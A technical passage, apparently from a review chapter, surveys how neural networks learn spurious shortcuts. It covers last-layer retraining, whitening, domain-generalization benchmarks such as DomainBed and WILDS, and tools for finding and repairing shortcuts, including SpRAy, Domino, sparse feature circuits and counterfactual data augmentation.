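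Yunis also fitted linear classifiers to the networks' middle layers. These classifiers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1 percent accuracy in networks from early rounds and 69.3 percent in networks from late ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So even networks whose answers did not depend on the photograph carried some information about it.

This is weak evidence that the networks had learned anything about cars. Yunis warns that the accuracies are probably too high, because the added classifier is nearly as large as the original network. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, since its random layers also preserve some information about the image. The scores from early and late rounds differ by about one standard deviation of the late score.

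Fitting a classifier to the middle layers tests whether the photograph's class can be decoded from them, while replacing the photograph tests whether the network uses that class. A feature that can be decoded but that the network does not use gives no protection until the output layer is changed.

### Where a new output layer falls short

Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted a new output layer to an ImageNet network using the repainted pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, in which texture no longer predicts the label. This raised the network's shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 percent. Training the whole network on these pictures had raised it to 81.4 percent, so most of that increase required a different representation.

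Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the collection had a colored patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. These are the accuracies before and after refitting:

| Group | Standard training | New output layer |
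|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a rise from 64.4 to 85.8 percent for the worst group because they define it as the group that did worst under standard training. By the usual definition, the worst group after refitting is harmless lesions without a patch, and the rise is from 64.4 to 77.7 percent.

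Heatmaps showed that the refitted model still responded to the patch in some pictures. Le and colleagues found that some individual neurons responded to the lesion, some to the patch, and some to both. An output layer can often undo simple mixing. For example, if one neuron measures lesion plus patch and another measures the patch alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. But some of the mixed neurons responded to the lesion only when no patch was present, and to the patch when there was one. Reweighting these neurons cannot recover the lesion information they lose when a patch is present. Le and colleagues caution that heatmaps can be inaccurate and that results from one dataset may not generalize.

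Editing the pictures to balance the dataset may have introduced a new shortcut. No malignant picture had a patch, so they pasted patches onto 60 of them for refitting and 479 for testing. In their table, the new model did better on malignant lesions with a patch than without one, the opposite of what the original shortcut would cause. It may have learned to recognize pasted patches as a sign of malignancy.

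A core feature can also be present but weak. Lampinen and colleagues studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). According to the summary in *Representation biases* (2025), networks favor the features they learn first, which tend to be simple or common in the data. Training a network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap between hard and easy features, but learning order did not explain all of it.

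### Why strong features attract the output layer

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that weak features are at a disadvantage even when a new output layer is trained. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's representation, and the usual training methods favor probes with small weights. Suppose a strong background feature takes the values −5 and 5, and a weak bird feature takes −1 and 1. To reach a margin of 1, a probe needs a weight of 0.2 on the background or 1 on the bird. The standard penalty is the square of the weight, so it is 25 times as large for a probe that uses the bird.

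Whitening transforms the representation so that its features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, which removes this difference. On Waterbirds, it raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without using any information about the background. Equalizing the variances without removing the correlations scored 23.6 points lower than whitening.

Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The method assumes that the strongest features are the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words, the supposedly spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not be a simple feature and may be needed to judge whether one sentence implies another. Adding whitening to deep feature reweighting helped significantly only on Waterbirds.

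### Balance in the refitting data

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the output layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. That would have made group labels unnecessary. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural collapse explained the improvement. In neural collapse, the representations of all training examples in a class shrink toward their average. Common groups dominate that average, so an output layer trained on collapsed examples might perform badly on rare groups, while one fitted to held-out examples would avoid the problem. But the networks didn't collapse in this way, even after more than three times the usual training.

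The researchers then varied the ratio of rare to common examples in both the training and the held-out data, from 1:20 to 1:1, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Training a new output layer on the held-out data clearly beat standard training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1:1, so equal groups were not always best.

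Earlier successes without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly. On Waterbirds, researchers had used part of the official validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, multiplies each example's loss by a factor proportional to

e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. As with the mistakes that Just Train Twice collects, many of these difficult examples come from the rare groups.

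### How much data the new layer needs

Engineers can also fit the new layer to reweighted data instead of a subsample, and Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate how much weight the rare examples need. They consider rare classes instead of rare groups, and assume normally distributed features and a squared-error loss. Let π be the rare class's share of the examples, and let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

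(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual weight. If the rare class makes up 20 percent of 1,000 examples and there are 200 features, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. When the averages of the two classes are four standard deviations apart, a weight of 7 gives an error rate of about 5.5 percent in each class, compared with 9.1 percent when engineers discard examples from the common class.

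The formula requires δ to be less than 2π. With 400 features in this example, no weight would equalize the error rates. In tests on CelebA portraits and CIFAR-10 photographs, smaller samples needed larger weights, as the theory predicts. The same reasoning may apply to groups, but these tests do not establish that.

### When to retrain the whole network

The most direct way to choose a repair is to compare a new output layer with a whole network trained on balanced data. On Waterbirds, the new layer reached 92.9 percent and a network trained with balanced backgrounds reached 91.9 percent, about the same, so full retraining would gain little. For shape bias, the new layer reached only 34.0 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for the whole network, so the lower layers need to change. When training a second network is impractical, the experiments offer some guidance. A small balanced dataset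 is likely to be enough if the original training data contained some exceptions to the shortcut, or if pretraining had already taught the network the core feature.

A network is more likely to need new training when a simple shortcut always works in training and the core feature is much harder to learn, as with the stacked cars and trucks. It may also need new training when the spurious feature suppresses its response to the core feature, as the patches seemed to do. The new training must also push the network to learn something different. Blocking the strongest directions did this for Yunis's small networks. On larger image networks, the method scored 30.4 percent on a new task, barely more than the 29.8 percent he got by combining networks trained from different random starting weights.

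Refitting the output layer also corrects reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut no longer predicts the label in the new data. If only the backgrounds are balanced, the new layer can still rely on a photographer's tag.

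## Whether special algorithms or larger models generalize better

Fitting a new output layer to balanced data requires knowing which shortcut to balance. Domain generalization is a harder problem, in which a model trains on labeled data from several environments and must then work in a new one with no data from it. Researchers have published more than thirty algorithms for this problem, most of which look for something that stays the same across the training environments. Engineers could instead pool the data and use standard training, or start from a larger model already trained on more varied data.

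### DomainBed

Published comparisons of these algorithms used different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, a software package that runs every algorithm under the same conditions. It started with seven image datasets. Two, including Colored MNIST, contain altered handwritten digits. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and another uses Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images. The remaining three also combine pictures from different sources or in different styles.

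The researchers withheld one environment at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Standard training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy in the withheld environments. CORAL, the best of the eight other algorithms, averaged 67.2 percent. It makes the averages and correlations of a network's features similar across environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) averaged 66.0 percent and Group DRO 65.5 percent.

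Group DRO clearly beat standard training on Waterbirds, where each group contained one kind of bird on one background. But in DomainBed each group is a whole environment, so giving a group more weight does not single out the examples on which a shortcut fails.

Standard training also beat the best earlier published results on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On PACS, it scored 85.7 percent, while the best earlier result was 84.5. They attribute the improvement to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recoloring the training images), but add that the competing algorithms might have improved just as much with the same changes. The study suggests that much of these algorithms' reported advantage came from comparisons with weak baselines, as Idrissi and colleagues found for Just Train Twice, but it doesn't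 show that the algorithms never work.

### Choosing a model without seeing the new environment

Researchers must still choose one of the 20 networks without validation images from the new environment. DomainBed compares three rules. The first picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. The second withholds each training environment in turn, picks the settings that do best on the withheld environments, and retrains on all the training environments. The third validates on images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it as a reference but do not consider it a valid benchmarking method.

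| Validation images from | Colored MNIST: standard / IRM | All seven datasets: standard / IRM | Best algorithm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Test environment | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% | 69.4% |

The results on Colored MNIST depend almost entirely on the rule for selecting a model. Suppose the test environment is the one where color matches the label in only 10 percent of images. In the other two, color matches in 80 and 90 percent, so a network that uses only color scores about 85 percent on validation images from them, while one that uses only shape scores at most 75 percent. The first rule, which selects by accuracy on those validation images, therefore picks the color network, even if IRM has also produced one that uses shape. The second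 rule withholds another environment for validation, which leaves IRM with a single training environment and no differences between environments to learn from.

With the third rule, IRM led by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST, so it had produced better networks that the other rules did not select. On the other six datasets, it averaged about 1.8 points below standard training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. Their table supports this, since switching from the first rule to the third raised standard training's average by 1.9 points, while no algorithm beat standard training by more than 0.9 points under the same rule.

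### Later benchmarks

In 2021, Koh and colleagues introduced WILDS, a collection of shifts that engineers face in practice, such as new hospitals and new camera locations. DomainBed's cartoons and rotated digits are not typical of these shifts. One WILDS task is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by people who are not in the training data. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that the model is less accurate for only a tenth of reviewers. Zhu and colleagues reproduce the official results, in which standard training scored 54.2 percent, Group DRO 53.3, CORAL 52.9 and IRM 52.4. The best special method they list scored 54.7, a lead smaller than the margin of error for standard training.

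Tuning also continued to matter on DomainBed itself. Zhu and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Teterwak and colleagues, which reports that ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of standard training, outperformed all recent special methods. Papers on new methods still report large gains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.0 percent accuracy for its method on four of the datasets, against 68.9 percent for standard training. The method pulls together the features of the same class in different environments and simulates the shift by withholding one training environment at a time. On one dataset, adding only the first of these steps to standard training raised accuracy from 77.5 to 79.6 percent, so the method probably helps. But the paper's main comparison leaves out ERM++, and its baseline is about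 half a point below the one Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported on the same four datasets.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that take several kinds of input. They trained 7,402 networks to compare standard training with eight special methods, giving each the same tuning budget and validating on the training environments. The table shows average accuracy for networks that used all the available inputs, such as video, sound and estimated motion. The last column is for networks trained on the test environment itself.

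| Task | Standard training | Best special method | MOOSA | Trained on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 67.5% | 74.5% |
| Actions of people, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 70.2% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults under different operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

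Dong and colleagues call the improvements over standard training marginal, which fits the sentiment results but not the 8-point gain on motor faults. The third column is optimistic because the best method varied and nobody could have known in advance which one to pick. Still, three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had higher average accuracy than standard training in all ten comparisons that used several training environments. MOOSA's lead ranged from about 1 to 8 points.

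This is better evidence for special methods than DomainBed provided, although the gains may have little to do with distribution shift. MOOSA and CMRF also change how a network balances its inputs, for example by keeping it from relying on video and neglecting sound. That could help just as much in familiar environments.

### Accuracy on the line

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had improved standard training with techniques meant to raise i.i.d. accuracy, and these also raised accuracy in new environments. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models and found that i.i.d. accuracy and accuracy under a shift usually have a strong positive correlation. The tests used variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and an artificial task about the position of objects. The correlation held across architectures, hyperparameters, amounts of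 training data and lengths of training.

A strong correlation between i.i.d. accuracy and accuracy after a shift implies that anyone who wants higher accuracy after such a shift can work on the i.i.d. score, for instance by training a larger model. The shift can still be harmful, because every model may lose 20 points while the better ones remain better.

The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues also found that 50 copies of one network, whose i.i.d. scores differed by only about 0.1 points, differed most under distortions. The two findings are compatible, because a trend across models of very different accuracy does not show which of 50 copies with nearly identical scores is the most robust.

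*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels and irrelevant features are enough to make the correlation negative. To fit a wrongly labeled example, a model has to use features unrelated to the task, much as the large networks of Sagawa and colleagues used noise to memorize exceptions. This may do little harm on the training distribution, but it can cause many errors when a shift changes those features. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error after a shift for linear classifiers, and report that shortcuts can make the problem worse by keeping the network from learning the core features.

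### Shifts that leave the shortcut working

If shortcuts are common, it is surprising that the models with the best i.i.d. scores usually do best elsewhere too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are responsible, because they do not contain the shifts that would make spurious features harmful. The rules for Colored MNIST show how this can happen:

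| Data | Color rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. test, color matches in 90% of images | 90% | 75% |
| New environment, color matches in 80% | 80% | 75% |
| New environment, color matches in 10% | 10% | 75% |

If a benchmark contained only the first new environment, the color rule would be more accurate both before and after the shift. Researchers would see accuracy on the line and conclude that standard training is robust. In the second new environment, the color rule would be less accurate. An earlier paper by Salaudeen and coauthors, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives theoretical evidence that to test whether a model has learned causal features, a benchmark needs a new environment where the spurious correlation reverses, or at least becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

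This explains why standard training can score best on a benchmark without having learned the intended features. It less clearly justifies the special algorithms. Reviews by new customers are a real shift, and if most real shifts leave the shortcut partly working, engineers lose accuracy by giving it up, as Nastl and Hardt found with tables of social and medical data. The objection matters most where a correlation could plausibly reverse, as with the asthma patients a hospital planned to send home.

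A harmful shift can also be hidden in an average. Suppose 700 of 1,000 test images have familiar backgrounds and 300 do not:

| Model | I.i.d. test | 700 familiar backgrounds | 300 unfamiliar backgrounds | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 40% | 78.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 60% | 74% |

Model A is better on the i.i.d. test and on the new images as a whole, but worse on the 300 images where the shortcut fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that uses gradients to find such subsets of test examples, on which a higher i.i.d. score predicts lower accuracy. It found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. A search for such examples might turn up some by chance, so the size of the subsets alone is not conclusive.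 But the paper also reports that the examples in a subset resemble one another in meaning, which chance would not explain.

The type of shift may also determine which algorithms can work. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that special methods do well when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between environments, as in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, and that the subtle, complicated shifts in DomainBed are much harder to exploit. Even on a favorable task, the advantage can shrink as the data grow. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0 percent in the new environment and standard training scored 69.0 percent. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0 and 90.0 percent.

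### When people disagree about the label

Pooling the data is close to the best possible strategy when one classifier can be right in every environment. Zhu and colleagues show how much it can cost when the right answer itself depends on the environment. For an input x and some information m about the environment, let the margin γ(x, m) be the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely. The improvement in accuracy from using m is at least

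average of [γ(x, m) if m changes the best answer, otherwise 0]

With two labels, the improvement is exactly this average. In the earlier example, 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of another called a sentence offensive, and the best pooled answer was "offensive". Knowing the reader's group changes the answer to "not offensive" for the second group, which is half of the readers. The margin for that group is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the improvement is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which matches the drop in error from 45 to 15 percent.

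Zhu and colleagues tested this on sentences that several people had rated on a five-point scale from negative to positive. About 40 percent of the ratings conflicted. A model that saw only the sentence predicted 49.1 percent of individual ratings correctly, and IRM, CORAL and Group DRO did no better. When the model also received a profile of the rater, including age and where the person grew up, it predicted 90.5 percent correctly. That is a surprisingly large gain from demographic facts, but a detailed profile could identify a single rater. If the same people rated both training and test sentences, the model could have learned their personal habits, which would not help it predict new raters' ratings.

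The Amazon reviews are a cleaner test because the reviewers were new. On this test, adding 20 other reviews by the same reviewer raised average accuracy from 72.2 to 73.4 percent.

### Changing the network instead of the algorithm

On PACS, a single classifier should be able to recognize a dog in any style, so Zhu and colleagues expected little benefit from information about the style. They used large and small versions of CLIP and of two networks that had learned from images alone, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The researchers left these networks unchanged, fitted a linear classifier to the pooled features from three styles and tested it on the fourth:

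| Pretrained network | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% | 96.1% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% | 95.4% |

A short description of the style added 0.4 to 1.6 points for the small networks and at most 0.8 for the large ones. In DomainBed, a ResNet-50 had scored 85.7 percent on the same task with standard training and 86.0 percent with the best special algorithm. Replacing the network therefore raised accuracy by up to 12.9 points, compared with 0.3 points for replacing the algorithm.

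BiT and ConvNeXt also did better than older networks in the experiments described earlier. These comparisons don't isolate size, because the networks also differed in their training data or architecture. Size seems to help within each family in the table, but the large DINOv3 did slightly worse than the older DINOv2.

### Whether the new environment is really new

A ResNet-50 trained on photographs has seen few sketches, but CLIP was trained on captioned web images that include drawings in many styles. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that the usual tests date from when researchers trained on ImageNet and could choose test images in styles it lacked. Web-scale datasets cover so many styles that they may already include the ones used in the tests. A high score on sketches could then mean that the model has learned to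 recognize dogs in any style, or that it has learned from sketches of dogs. To find out which, researchers would need to train a comparable model on web images without sketches.

The problem extends beyond web data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) makes a similar objection to DomainBed, whose networks were mostly pretrained on ImageNet. The definition of domain generalization doesn't specify whether this is allowed. When two algorithms start from different pretrained weights, a difference in their scores may come from what the networks learned during pretraining.

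The overlap helps someone who needs a classifier for sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice is to collect some labeled cartoons, and web datasets supply these on an enormous scale. But overlap does not guarantee that a model will work in environments the web does not cover, such as a new scanner or a hospital's private records. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen similarly criticizes a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

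### Shortcuts that remain in larger models

Broader data help most when they contain exceptions to a shortcut. They help much less when even the best possible model would lower its training loss by using the spurious feature, such as ink marks that indicate what a doctor suspected. More accurate networks can also learn more about spurious features, as Xiao and colleagues found with image backgrounds.

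Several of the experiments described earlier fit this account, including the ones where logos misled CLIP and where pathology foundation models encoded the medical center. The experiment with the surnames of invented people is unusually informative about scale because the researchers controlled the correlation and varied the size of the language model. Using a larger model did not help.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are harder to test for shortcuts because they aren't trained to predict a fixed set of labels and their training data are too varied for anyone to annotate every possible cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) therefore starts from questions in existing datasets of real images. It identifies 124 spurious correlations and pairs each original question with ten artificial images that contain the same misleading cue, which gives 1,364 multiple-choice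 questions. The paper also fine-tunes models on some of the correlations and tests them on others. The fine-tuned models did better on unfamiliar cases with misleading cues but worse on ordinary questions. They may have learned to rely less on context in general, even when it would help.

These questions all contain cues chosen to mislead, so a model's score on them cannot show how often it would make such errors in ordinary use. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that newer language models can do without cues that older ones seemed to depend on. It is much harder to tell how much of this improvement came from scale itself. Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot measure how strongly a cue predicted the answer in that data, or check whether the test cases were new to the model.

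## Finding unknown shortcuts and repairing the data

Most of the remedies described so far work only if the spurious feature has been identified, and an i.i.d. test doesn't reveal it. Researchers therefore look for it in explanations of single decisions, the examples a model gets wrong, and features inside the network.

### Clustering explanations

Heatmaps exposed the photographer's tag in the horse pictures, but nobody can study a heatmap for every image in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated most of this work with a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

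1. Calculate a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps to each other and look for clusters with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate how distinct the clusters are from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next indicates well-separated clusters.
5. Show the clusters to a person, who judges whether each strategy is sound.

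The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. If a neuron has a relevance of 6, and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. Every layer passes on the full amount, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

The researchers used SpRAy to notice the aeroplane padding, which they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Because the method compares explanations rather than answers, it can separate two strategies that both give the right label, and it doesn't need any errors to work from. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a follow-up, uses the intermediate results of the clustering to draw a two-dimensional map in which images with similar explanations lie close together, so a person can look for clusters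 by eye.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not which property of those parts mattered. This is enough to identify a shortcut such as a tag in a corner, but much less informative about a color cast, which covers the same pixels as the object.

### Searching the errors

Another approach is to look for what a model's mistakes have in common. Models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model tends to miss patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain, which could be fatal. Hospital records may not show who had a drain, so nobody can look up the model's accuracy for this group.

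Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for such groups, which they call slices, in three steps:

1. Represent every input as a list of numbers, using a model such as CLIP that places images and text in the same space.
2. Fit a statistical model that forms clusters of inputs with similar content, similar true labels and similar predictions. One cluster might contain the untreated patients whom the detector calls healthy.
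3. Use the shared space to find a phrase that describes each cluster.

The Domino paper tested its method on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a model and a known group of examples on which it did badly, because the group was rare, had many wrong labels, or lacked a cue that usually went with the label. Domino found the group in 36 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35 percent.

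So it missed almost two-thirds of the groups, even though every case contained one. The search also works only if the data contain exceptions. If every collapsed lung in a hospital's archive came with a drain, the detector would make no mistakes there that revealed the shortcut, though heatmaps might still highlight the drain.

### Switching off internal features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) deals with training data that contains no exceptions to the shortcut. A classifier had to tell from a text whether a person was a professor or a nurse, and in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so group DRO would have had no atypical examples to give more weight to.

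The researchers looked inside the language model on which the classifier was built. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of simpler features:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. For any one text, most of the fᵢ are zero. People rated these features much easier to interpret than neurons.

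The next step is to estimate how the classifier's score m would change if a feature were zero:

change in m ≈ −fᵢ(x) × (change in m per unit of fᵢ)

If a feature has a strength of 3 and each extra unit adds 0.5 to the score for "nurse", switching it off should lower that score by about 1.5. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength. A person then looks at what the most influential features respond to and switches off those unrelated to the profession. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a feature that detects feminine pronouns.

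These are the results on test data in which gender and profession were unrelated:

| Classifier | Answers match profession | Answers match gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues came within three points of the classifier trained on balanced data without using any balanced examples. But a person had to recognize the unwanted features, and gender is easy to recognize. The language model was also tiny by current standards, with 70 million parameters. The autoencoders left 1 to 15 percent of the variation in its activations unexplained, and a cue could remain in that part.

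### Patterns that a computer can test

For text, the search can start from the data. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction in MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59 percent of the pairs with it are. This makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular classifier uses it. *UNMASK* describes an automatic procedure that checks both:

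1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a test for a negation in the hypothesis.
2. A program runs the tests on 5,000 examples. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. For each pattern, the program collects examples in which the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. It drops the pattern unless the classifier chooses the associated label unusually often.
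4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of an example without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the answer still holds.
5. The program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A significant fall means that the classifier depended on the pattern.

The procedure selected ten patterns from MultiNLI, including word overlap, negation and the length of the hypothesis. BERT depended on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, depended on six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", although its odds ratio was 10. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not always become a shortcut.

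The count of nine may be too high, because the edit removed all the patterns in an example together, and three of the ten patterns were versions of word overlap. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit for each pattern. The edits were mostly sound, since the label was still correct in 94 of the 100 that were audited.

On film reviews, the procedure found words that strongly predicted the label but none that the classifier depended on. *UNMASK* treats this as the right result, since such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. But the edits can only show that no single word was essential, because replacing "terrible" with "awful" removes a pattern and leaves the classifier with equally good evidence.

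The patterns can also replace hand-made group labels. On the online comments of CivilComments, refitting BERT's output layer with groups based on the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 70.1 percent with groups labeled by people. The patterns included words for six of the eight demographic identities in the official labels, although the procedure did not use those labels. Groups based on simple word counts, filtered in the same way, gave 68.2 percent. With another correction method, word counts did better than *UNMASK*, so the value of the extra search depends on which method is used.

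In a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, the procedure found that preferences were associated with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. It did not test whether any reward model relies on these cues, so they are only cues that a model could use. The procedure cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, because nobody can write them as a simple test on the text.

### Whether the tools help people

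A method for detecting shortcuts can work well for researchers who planted the cue but fail for someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation on models that verifiably relied on cues the researchers had added to the training images. The explanations were heatmaps, measures of a model's sensitivity to a chosen concept, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a decision. None was effective when the user did not know the cue in advance, and the results were especially poor for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

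Heatmap methods also wrongly suggested that models relied on a cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) assesses some explanations more favorably and proposes a common scale for comparing them. The success with the horse pictures is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' findings, because a printed tag is visible and sits apart from the horse.

Error groups are also difficult to interpret. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports a study in which people looked at groups found by such tools and suggested what the images had in common. People formed different hypotheses about the same group. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind.

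A user who looks only at a model's errors can misjudge their cause. Suppose a tool returns 20 misclassified photographs, and 15 of them show streets at night. The user may conclude that the model fails at night, even if the collection contains 1,000 night scenes and the model is right about 950 of them. The user can check this conclusion by testing the model on new images that match the description, or by editing the suspected cue, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the photographer's tag.

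### Editing the training examples

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can change the data so that it stops working. In counterfactual augmentation, an editor makes the smallest change to an example that reverses its label, and the model trains on both versions. For instance:

- *Original, positive:* "A gripping horror film. My children sat still for two hours."
- *Edited, negative:* "A tedious horror film. My children sat still for two hours."

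Suppose 80 of 100 horror film reviews in the data are negative, so "horror" predicts a bad review. Adding a copy of each review, edited to reverse its verdict, gives 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and the word no longer predicts anything. The editor did not have to know that "horror" was a problem. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people write such edits in 2020. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while those trained on both kinds did well on both. The test partly measured how well classifiers had learned the same editors' habits, so it is weaker evidence about reviews from elsewhere.

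The method's weakness follows from the same arithmetic. A sentence saying that children sat still is modest evidence that a film is good. If the editors change only the adjectives, that sentence appears equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it along with "horror". Joshi and He objected in 2022 that edits covering few features can keep a model from learning the core features that the editors left alone. Editors may also reuse the same few words, which creates a new cue.

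Targeted augmentation, a term from Gao and colleagues (2023), keeps the label unchanged and randomizes only the spurious feature. A program might cut an animal out of a camera-trap picture and paste it into scenes from other cameras. Unlike counterfactual augmentation, this requires the developers to know the cue. Their choice of what to randomize also matters, because habitat can help identify a species even when the view from a particular camera does not. Randomizing even a well-chosen cue can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, as Xiao and colleagues found when they randomized backgrounds.

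Software now writes many of these edits. For the 2025 project described in *UNMASK*, Christopher Jaimes used word statistics to find suspicious pairs of words and a language model to rewrite premises so that the correct label changed. For images, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) combines the search for a shortcut with the repair. An image generator changes each picture slightly until the biased model changes its answer, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If making a watermark bolder changes the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher rejects the new answer. CFKD then adds the edited picture to the training data with its old label, so that the data contains an exception to the shortcut.

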